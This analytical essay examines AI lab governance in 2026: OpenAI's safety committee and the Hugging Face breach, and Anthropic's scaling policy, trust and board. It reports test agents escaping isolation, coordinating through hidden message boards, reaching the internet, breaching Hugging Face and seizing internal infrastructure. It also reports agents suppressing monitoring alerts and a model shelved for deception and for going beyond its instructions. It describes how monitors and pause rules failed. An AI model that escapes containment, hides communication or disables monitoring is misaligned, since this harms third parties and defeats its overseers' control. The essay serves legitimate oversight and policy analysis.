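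By August 2026 the older framework needed revision for a more urgent reason, because OpenAI's Astra model was approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and some of the company's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

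The existing text had no safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level, and had committed to halting further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it as GPT-6 Astra by the end of the month.

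OpenAI can reasonably reply that it did specify safeguards, because its September announcement described them and the framework does not require the company to record them in a particular place. But executives who choose safeguards for a particular model shortly before they want to release it are under more pressure to accept what is already available. The committee is also in a weaker position because it has no earlier written standard to compare with their proposal.

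On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs. Its safety news page, *Safety*, listed nine items from October 7 to November 9, none of them a new *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI could have published a revised version elsewhere on the site, but such an important document would very probably have been on the list.

### The delays that Kolter described

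The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, members had delayed a model by asking questions or requesting more data before their final review. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and describes it as encouraging, but notes that the dates and reasons remain unknown.

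This is more than Boeing's directors could have shown before the second 737 MAX crash. It suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before their release, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not guarantee. It also suggests that the committee exerts much of its influence by asking questions. A director who is unsure about a test may find it hard to justify a veto but can easily ask to see the failed attempts. If the release has to wait for the answer, the right to demand information also lets the committee delay it.

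Kolter's word "requested" leaves some doubt about how much power the committee has. If executives agreed each time, nobody yet knows what would happen if they refused. They may have agreed because they respect the committee's judgement, or because it has asked only for short delays that were easy to accept. It would help to know how long the delays were and whether the safeguards changed as a result. Kolter also has an interest in describing his committee as effective, though he was speaking under oath.

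His testimony came before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level. Delays that were easy to accept in 2025 may be much harder to accept when a model is further ahead of its competitors and customers are waiting for it.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

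OpenAI's public explanation did not identify who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company as a whole. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral" but does not say who inside the company made it.

The *Preparedness Framework* gave the decision to Altman or someone he had designated, with advice from the SAG. Jain's reasons fit that process. A model with High or Critical abilities needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues something its developers did not intend. Two ways to make the case for release are to show that the model has very few signs of deception and to show that it reliably follows instructions, even vague ones. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did badly on both, so OpenAI would have had to rely on controls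 outside the model, such as monitoring and restricted permissions.

The SSC could also have told the company to hold the model back, or safety staff could have withdrawn it before anyone asked the leadership for a decision. OpenAI's silence about the committee's role is weak evidence either way. The company would presumably want credit for a committee that worked, but the two earlier delays became public only because Kolter had to testify about the committee. Altman or his delegate most likely made the decision, because that is the normal route.

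The decision was a commercial sacrifice for OpenAI, whoever made it. The announcement came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it would still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the problems.

Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be trusted to make it, because each has strong financial reasons to release its best model and a more careful company may lose customers to a less careful one. The SSC partly addresses the financial incentive, because its members must not put shareholders' interests first. It can do little about competition, because it controls only OpenAI's releases and cannot stop a competitor from taking advantage of a delay.

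### What the committee may lack

Not For Private Gain published its criticisms in early September 2026. The most serious criticism is about time and staff. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people for grant-making and general operations but had not appointed a chief executive. The agreements require the company to give the Foundation the resources and people it reasonably needs.

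The committee needs its own staff because its information would normally come from the executives it is judging. The *Preparedness Framework* lets it demand reports "from OpenAI Leadership". An assistant who worked only for the committee could read the logs, talk to the engineers and notice if a summary had left out some interrupted tests. Internal auditors do this kind of work at other companies. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which part-time directors could hardly do well by reading summaries.

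The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed, such as outside lawyers, technical advisers, or company staff on loan. Staff on loan would be better than nobody, but they might hesitate to embarrass the chief executive if they expect to return to jobs under him.

The coalition also objects to the overlap between the two boards, which at the time shared every director except Kolter. David Vélez and Robin Vince had recently joined both, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. To manage the conflict, the agreements require directors on both boards to attend yearly training on their separate duties. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the board itself decides which directors qualify as independent.

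Overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's helps oversight in one respect, because directors who serve on both know the company's plans and can ask about a model months before its release. A completely separate board might be more independent but hear less, much as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts. When safety is at stake, the legal conflict should be smaller than it looks, because the company's directors then have the same duty to the mission as the Foundation's directors.

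The Foundation has its own financial conflict, though. Its stake in OpenAI, which funds its charitable work, was worth almost $200 billion in September 2026. Halting a release could lower the value of that stake and leave less money for grants. Even a director with no personal investment in the company might see that as a loss to the mission.

Secrecy makes all these problems harder to judge. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold some details of a particular delay, since an explanation might reveal a weakness it had not yet fixed. That reason does not apply to the contract that defines the committee's powers. The contract's terms will matter even more if OpenAI sells shares to the public, as it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the sale.

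### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC a few days after the criticisms appeared. He led research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as "an independent voice" and argued that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

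In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives his personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He calls his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and is encouraged that the other members of the committee take the issues seriously. He also wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the committee's delays are weak evidence so far because they have not been explained.

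His expertise answers part of the criticism, because he will know what to ask about a test, but it doesn't give the committee any staff. He also has another job, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations.

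Those recusals apply only to his government work. They prevent him from judging OpenAI's models for the government while he helps oversee the company, so the government loses one of its most experienced people on evaluations. At OpenAI he can take part in any release decision, though he presumably cannot share confidential information about competitors that he learned in his government job.

The appointment also seems to meet one of the attorneys general's conditions. OpenAI had until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano qualifies because he is only an observer on the company's board. The Foundation did not say it appointed him for this purpose, but it linked the appointment to the commitments it made in 2025.

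Another condition, which is harder to check, requires the company to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, what resources the committee had and how the committee had heard about safety incidents. The company's safety news page did not list the report by November 9, but OpenAI might have published it as general company news instead, so this does not show that the company missed the deadline.

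## The Hugging Face incident of 2026: how early warnings travelled inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in late May and late June. But the people who led the response to a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the most important of these signs, and the tests resumed two days later. The warnings seem to have stalled between teams, and there is no public evidence that anyone hid one from an executive or a director.

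### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reach the internet and search other companies' systems for answers. Most of this behaviour came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

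Between July 11 and 13 the agents got into Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. On July 19 they took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models. Its monitors of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests.

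Much of OpenAI's formal reporting process did not apply to the experimental model because it was not meant for release. The decision process in the *Preparedness Framework* begins before a release, and the SSC's clearest power is to halt one. Without a planned release, executives have no deadline for showing anyone the evidence. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Agents that escape their isolation arguably fit that description, but someone first has to recognise what they are doing.

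### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents were leaving one another messages and had reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
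| July 5 | The agents' activity had knocked out a shared internal service late the previous day | Responders opened a security incident. Its leaders did not know of the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until July 19 |
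| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders traced the alert to the tests and began stopping them, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
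| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | The public |

Two groups had therefore seen the message board before July 5, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it. The June responders had understood a good deal, including that the agents were using the message board's host to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI describes the June alert in its technical report but omits it from the shorter account published the same day. Anyone reading only the shorter account would think staff had noticed the agents' behaviour once before July, when they had noticed it twice.

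The June advice may have seemed reasonable because the test asked agents to attack software, which gave the on-call staff an innocent explanation for an alert about attack-like behaviour. To see that this was more than a false alarm, they would have needed to know that agents in other experiments had been reaching the internet since May.

In July the responders blocked the route the agents had used to reach the internet and rebuilt the damaged service. This also erased the message board, which the leaders did not know about. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another route. Some were running on a model that had trained while the first message board existed. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating for weeks, they would have had less reason to think that closing one route was enough.

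OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its own staff had given earlier notice, with an observation in late May, about 46 days before the breach, and an alert in June, 14 days before it.

### Where a rule could have forced escalation

A rule could have required staff to tell the heads of safety and security within a day whenever an isolated model reached the internet. The team that saw this happen in late May would then not have needed to decide whether it was important. Boeing's board adopted a similar deadline for serious incidents after the 737 MAX crashes, but a deadline helps only if the rule also defines which events staff must report.

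In June the on-call staff did make a decision, so a different rule was needed. OpenAI could have required a second person from outside the team running the test to review any decision to let a flagged test continue. Even a weekly review meeting would have considered the case before July 11.

The restart on July 7 was probably the best opportunity to bring up what teams had seen in May and June. Restarting a test is rarely urgent, and a few more days' delay would have done OpenAI little harm. If the approver had been required to ask other teams whether they had seen similar behaviour, someone might well have mentioned the earlier observations. Checking would have been easier if every team had recorded incidents in the same place.

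OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report is slightly more cautious, saying that they "could have". In August OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings, so the published account covers the agents' behaviour much more fully than it covers staff decisions.

It is not publicly known what the SSC was told before July, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive heard about the agents in May or June. After July 19, teams reported regularly to executive leadership. On July 24 a spokesperson said that outside advisers were helping with the review and that the SSC was overseeing it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). According to the August report, the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance processes, but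 the report does not give the date when directors first heard of the problem or describe anything the committee asked for or changed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee interviewed the team from May and the on-call staff from June, who could have told it a lot.

### The repairs and whose authority they strengthened

OpenAI is adding rules on misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for safety incidents. The rules will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. They give responders more support when they make an unpopular decision to stop a run, and they should make one identifiable person answerable for a restart. But the August report does not specify which jobs will hold these powers. The rule will be much weaker if the head of the team running the test approves the restart than if the head of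 safety does.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts. These alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule gives staff on call more authority, because previously someone had to make the case for stopping a test.

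On July 19 the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The agents took control of the research cluster during that time. A pause 30 minutes after the alert, at 12:33, would have come more than three hours before they gained full control of the first machine there. The June alert was also genuine, so the 30-minute rule would have favoured a pause then too. However, the rule covers only alerts in the highest category, and both alerts came from a general cybersecurity tool. Staff might have put the June alert in a lower category.

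OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier training runs call for a safety case. Another member of staff must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond, according to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists these leaders as the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it announced them.

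A head of safety with a veto can stop a run without persuading the head of research that it is dangerous. Several vetoes also make it more likely that somebody will catch a mistake. If each of three leaders had a 60 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw and they judged independently, at least one would notice it 94 per cent of the time. But all three would read the same safety case. If its author had never heard about the agents' messages, they might miss the problem as easily as a single reader would. The dissenting report would help only if its writer had other sources.

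The vetoes apply to training runs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. The message board had first appeared during training in May, so a leader could have used a veto then under these guidelines, unless the information about the board stayed with another team.

The guidelines also make the leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case and for their response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. This gives those leaders a personal reason to take safety seriously, but it could also give them a reason to keep minor incidents quiet, unless reporting late hurts their reviews more than the incident itself.

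Other fixes don't require anyone to make a decision. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training run should pause automatically. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online anyway. Such a system could have stopped the agents in May, even if no one understood what they were doing. The central stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds, still requires someone to order it.

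Automatic stops depend on working monitors. In October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A person who can see the agents' work without relying on the monitors is therefore still valuable.

Most of these changes strengthen people in management or the systems they run. The main exception is that safety cases must be open to internal oversight bodies such as the SSC, and auditors must have enough access to check the claims in them. Directors could use this access to look at the evidence before a training run as well as before a release, but it doesn't give them a veto of their own.

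### The pauses in August and September

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also moved staff to security and alignment work, which it said greatly set back its research.

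OpenAI says it paused a second time, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The response was much stronger than in May, when staff saw an agent get online but the experiments continued.

OpenAI has not publicly identified who ordered the September pause. Senior management most likely did, because it runs training day to day and can stop it without calling a meeting. The SSC might also have requested or approved the pause. If it ordered the pause, that would be its first known intervention in training. One of the leaders with a veto might also have acted, but OpenAI published the guidelines only after the pause had begun.

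### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that they broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

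Part of the case concerns warnings that OpenAI allegedly ignored. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the claim that obvious signs of agents escaping their test environment had appeared in the weeks before the attack. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of testing models that it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", which in the reported allegations means weak monitoring and a flawed test environment. The reported allegations do not address what the SSC's members knew, even though the suit names the Foundation, whose board the committee belongs to.

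The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company withheld details of the full set. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It points to the technical report, the independent investigation it commissioned and the safeguards it has added since July.

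The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. It might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. Even so, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

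The case may also reveal what OpenAI's directors knew, as earlier lawsuits revealed what directors at Boeing and OpenAI knew. If Bonta's lawyers obtain the committee's papers, they could establish whether its members had heard before July about 27 incidents, more than 80, or none.

### Would a board line have helped?

A direct line to the board would probably have made little difference in late May. People use such a line when they think they have something serious to report, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests the team recognised how serious its observation was. A shorter route helps only if the first person knows they have a warning to pass on. The earlier invented example, in which a warning passes through two or four people, assumes that they do.

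If the team had reported it anyway, part-time directors would have received a note that an agent had left a message in a software store, along with many other reports of odd behaviour. Kolter, an AI researcher, might have seen the danger at once. But if OpenAI had sent the committee all of the more than 80 incidents with equal emphasis, this one could easily have been lost. Boeing's directors also received many reports of problems before the door-plug accident.

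As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the executive reporting line did no better than the board's. The managers who led the July response lacked information that other employees had, and a chief executive who depended on them would have lacked it too. The incident is therefore better evidence for giving someone access to every team's incident records and the job of comparing them than for choosing one reporting line over the other.

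That person could report to the head of safety, who could act faster, or to the SSC, which would make it easier to question a restart that research leaders wanted. An internal auditor reporting to the board could later check whether either of them was doing the job. OpenAI's repairs mostly rely on management, which is sensible for decisions that staff must make within 30 minutes. It is less obviously right for a restart, where there is time for someone independent to review the decision.

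Directors could also have helped without hearing about any particular incident. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor the tests that led to the attack. A committee that asked for a list of unmonitored experiments could have questioned that choice months earlier, even if nobody had noticed the message board.

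## Anthropic: a responsible scaling officer, a board and a trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then report their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that selects most of the board. The company's safety framework requires the directors and trustees to approve the decision in only one situation. OpenAI's SSC has broader power because it can halt a release on safety grounds.

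### From the risk report to the decision

The framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and centres on "risk reports", which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models if the risk that they will sabotage human plans or automate AI research is much greater than with earlier models. The report must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risks.

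| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Anthropic's own experts | Assess the risks and write the report |
| Feedback | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | Look for gaps and weak reasoning |
| Decision | The chief executive and the RSO | Judge whether the assessment is adequate and settle any plans for training or release |
| Notification | The board and the LTBT | Receive the report, the decision and the staff feedback |
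| Special approval | The board and the LTBT | Approve the report if it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors |
| External review | Reviewers whom the LTBT has approved | Comment publicly on the report, in some cases only |

The chief executive and the RSO share the decision, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. It also does not specify who appoints the RSO, who sets the RSO's pay, or whether the RSO meets directors without the chief executive. An RSO who wanted to block a release might therefore be opposing the person who controls their job. The IIA's standards protect the head of internal audit on appointment, pay and private meetings with directors.

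The policy is better at preserving disagreement. In the invented example of the model that took over a power network, two reviewers placed the model above the danger threshold, but the recommendation left out their view. At Anthropic, the directors would see that view if the reviewers had submitted it as feedback on the report. At least 200 employees also receive the full report, and an engineer among them could notice that five interrupted attempts were missing.

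The hypothetical finding might never enter a risk report, though. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's law and other regulations. The approval steps in the table are part of the RSP, so they would not necessarily apply to a model that could attack a power network.

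Another weakness is timing, because risk reports do not accompany each new release. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy sets out no step at which the board receives or approves it. If an internal model poses similar risks, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the danger to publish an analysis. The next full report must also review how the company decided to use such models internally and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. By then, staff may have been using a model for months. The directors could well have heard about it earlier, but their source would have been the chief executive, who sits on the board.

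### The decision that needs the board and the trust

Anthropic might conclude that a model is dangerous but that releasing it would add little to the danger already posed by competitors' models. The policy calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis". If it plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the risk report.

This is a sensible place for a veto. Executives could use the argument to justify almost any release if competitors were careless enough, and those who feared losing a race would find it especially tempting. But Anthropic needs approval from the directors and trustees only when the argument plays a "major" role in the decision. When it relies on the argument "partly", it must add an analysis of competitors' models, the benefits of going ahead, and its own efforts to warn the public. The RSO's duties include making judgement calls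 on how to interpret the policy, so the RSO would probably decide whether the board gets to review a decision that the RSO helped to make. Directors who received the report could object to that interpretation, but only after the chief executive and the RSO had approved it.

Outside reviewers usually receive a risk report after the board and the trust do. Anthropic must use them when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and redacts so much that an outside researcher could not judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report within a week of the board and the trust. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their findings might appear 37 days after the directors first saw the report. The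 company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

### What changed between versions

The first RSP, published in September 2023, had a stricter rule on pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards and gave the RSO more duties. It also dropped the idea of having the board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often.

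With that update, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the policy in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk but concluded that it needed a better way to track its compliance. Admitting to a three-day delay is a good sign, although a company would find small failures easier to publish than large ones.

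Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed on February 24, 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are containing the risk. In April, version 3.1 added a reminder that the company may also pause whenever it sees fit. Staff who defend the rewrite say the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

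The rewrite also affects what employees can report. In 2024, an employee who saw the company training a model without the required safeguards could report a breach of the policy. In 2026, the same employee might only be disagreeing with a judgement that the chief executive and the RSO were entitled to make.

Version 3.2, of April 29, 2026, strengthened the LTBT. The trustees can now request an external review, public or private, of all or part of a risk report. The company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief them regularly on training, test results and safeguards. The trust therefore has both of the rights described earlier for boards, to be informed and to demand information. The right to request a review helps trustees who are not AI experts, because an expert can check the executives' reasoning for them. But a review does not suspend the decision while the trustees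 wait for the result.

Version 3.4, however, slightly narrowed access to the full report. All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive it. Most of them now receive a version with minimal redactions, and the full report goes to the group of at least 200. Anthropic said that some of the information is extremely sensitive and that the company is growing. Both are fair reasons, but fewer people can now check the full report for omissions.

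### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic also has a noncompliance policy for employees who think the company is breaking the RSP. Reports can be anonymous and have gone to the RSO by default. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed an earlier version of the policy and found that Anthropic used an outside service, NAVEX, for anonymous reports, and that research partners and testing organisations seemed able to use it too. AIWI stressed that this was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct and lawbreaking under policies it had not made public.

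It is awkward for the RSO to receive these reports because he or she carries out the policy, interprets it and approves decisions under it. A complaint that the policy was misapplied may therefore be a complaint about the RSO. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, sent anonymous reports to the RSO but let staff take complaints about the RSO's own conduct to the board. Version 3.4 keeps that route to the board. For all reports, it also requires a choice of recipients that includes at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

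A board member can also be a company executive. Before October 2024, the RSO was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, and the board member who handled complaints about him was Daniela Amodei, the company's president. An employee who complained to the board about the RSO would have reached another senior executive. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, became RSO with the 2024 update, according to *Anthropic Updates Responsible Scaling Policy with Clearer Safety Tiers*. Version 3.4 of the policy names neither the RSO nor the board contact. Its rules would still allow Daniela Amodei to be the contact, or her brother Dario, the chief executive. A director with no job at the company would be a much better choice, but the policy does not require one.

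Directors also receive a quarterly update on all complaints, including those the company has not substantiated. If an investigation substantiates a complaint and finds a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly. The quarterly update is more valuable than these notifications because it includes complaints that managers have dismissed. But directors would learn little from a bare count of complaints, as Boeing's directors did.

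Anthropic promises to protect people who report a breach from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are separate from any channel the law provides.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its noncompliance policy to add more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could matter in cases like the one at OpenAI in May, when a team saw an agent reach the internet. That team was unlikely to accuse anyone of a violation but might have asked a question.

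### How the trust chooses directors

When it created the LTBT, Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that status left its directors directly accountable only to shareholders. The trust holds Class T shares, which elect some of the directors but carry no right to profits. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

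The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held them on October 7.

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The LTBT | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

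When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. They lost that majority when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by early October, so for more than four months the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The trust's directors could not outvote the others during that time, even though the trust had the right to a majority. If the board splits evenly, Dario Amodei has the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest.

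The vacancy matters less when the trust itself must approve a decision. If Anthropic wanted to release a model mainly because competitors' models were just as dangerous, the trustees could block the release even if the board supported it. On other questions they have to work through the directors they choose, which is slow when a release is only a week away. The company must also notify the trustees before some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trustees can then ask their directors to oppose the step, and they can elect and remove directors.

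### Does the trust have enough expertise and power?

In July 2026 the trust had four members: Neil Buddy Shah, its chair, who comes from global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic says that they own no shares in the company and that it pays them only for their time. Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over who oversees it.

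None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic originally described a trust of five people whose expertise would include AI safety. When Bernanke joined, the company summed up the trustees' experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics." The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Shah similarly describes its role as appointing directors who will balance the company's public mission with its duty to stockholders.

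Choosing directors may require good judgement about people more than an ability to read test logs, and the trustees can now call on outside reviewers. Some of the directors they chose have relevant experience. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. But Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Dario Amodei is presumably the director who knows most about AI models, so the board may depend on the person it is supposed to oversee when it faces technical questions. OpenAI's SSC has at least two AI specialists among its members.

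Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public also raises the question of who could overrule the trust. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes a new share that will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders will control this share through a company they own, which will let them decide who fills the board seats that the trust does not. Other employees will receive a class of shares that vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

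Before the filing, loops had found no clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit how the trust chooses directors. The trust would probably be safer under the arrangement in the filing than if outside investors could abolish it, since the founders created it and would need their employees' support to overrule it. But employees may not be a dependable check. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, many of whom had valuable shares at stake, sided with their chief executive against the board.

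The founders' votes could also complicate the RSO's position. If Kaplan still holds the post, he will be one of the seven people who choose the directors in the non-trust seats, and those directors would oversee decisions he made with the chief executive. According to the filing, Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, so an executive leads the meetings at which directors discuss executives' decisions.

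### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

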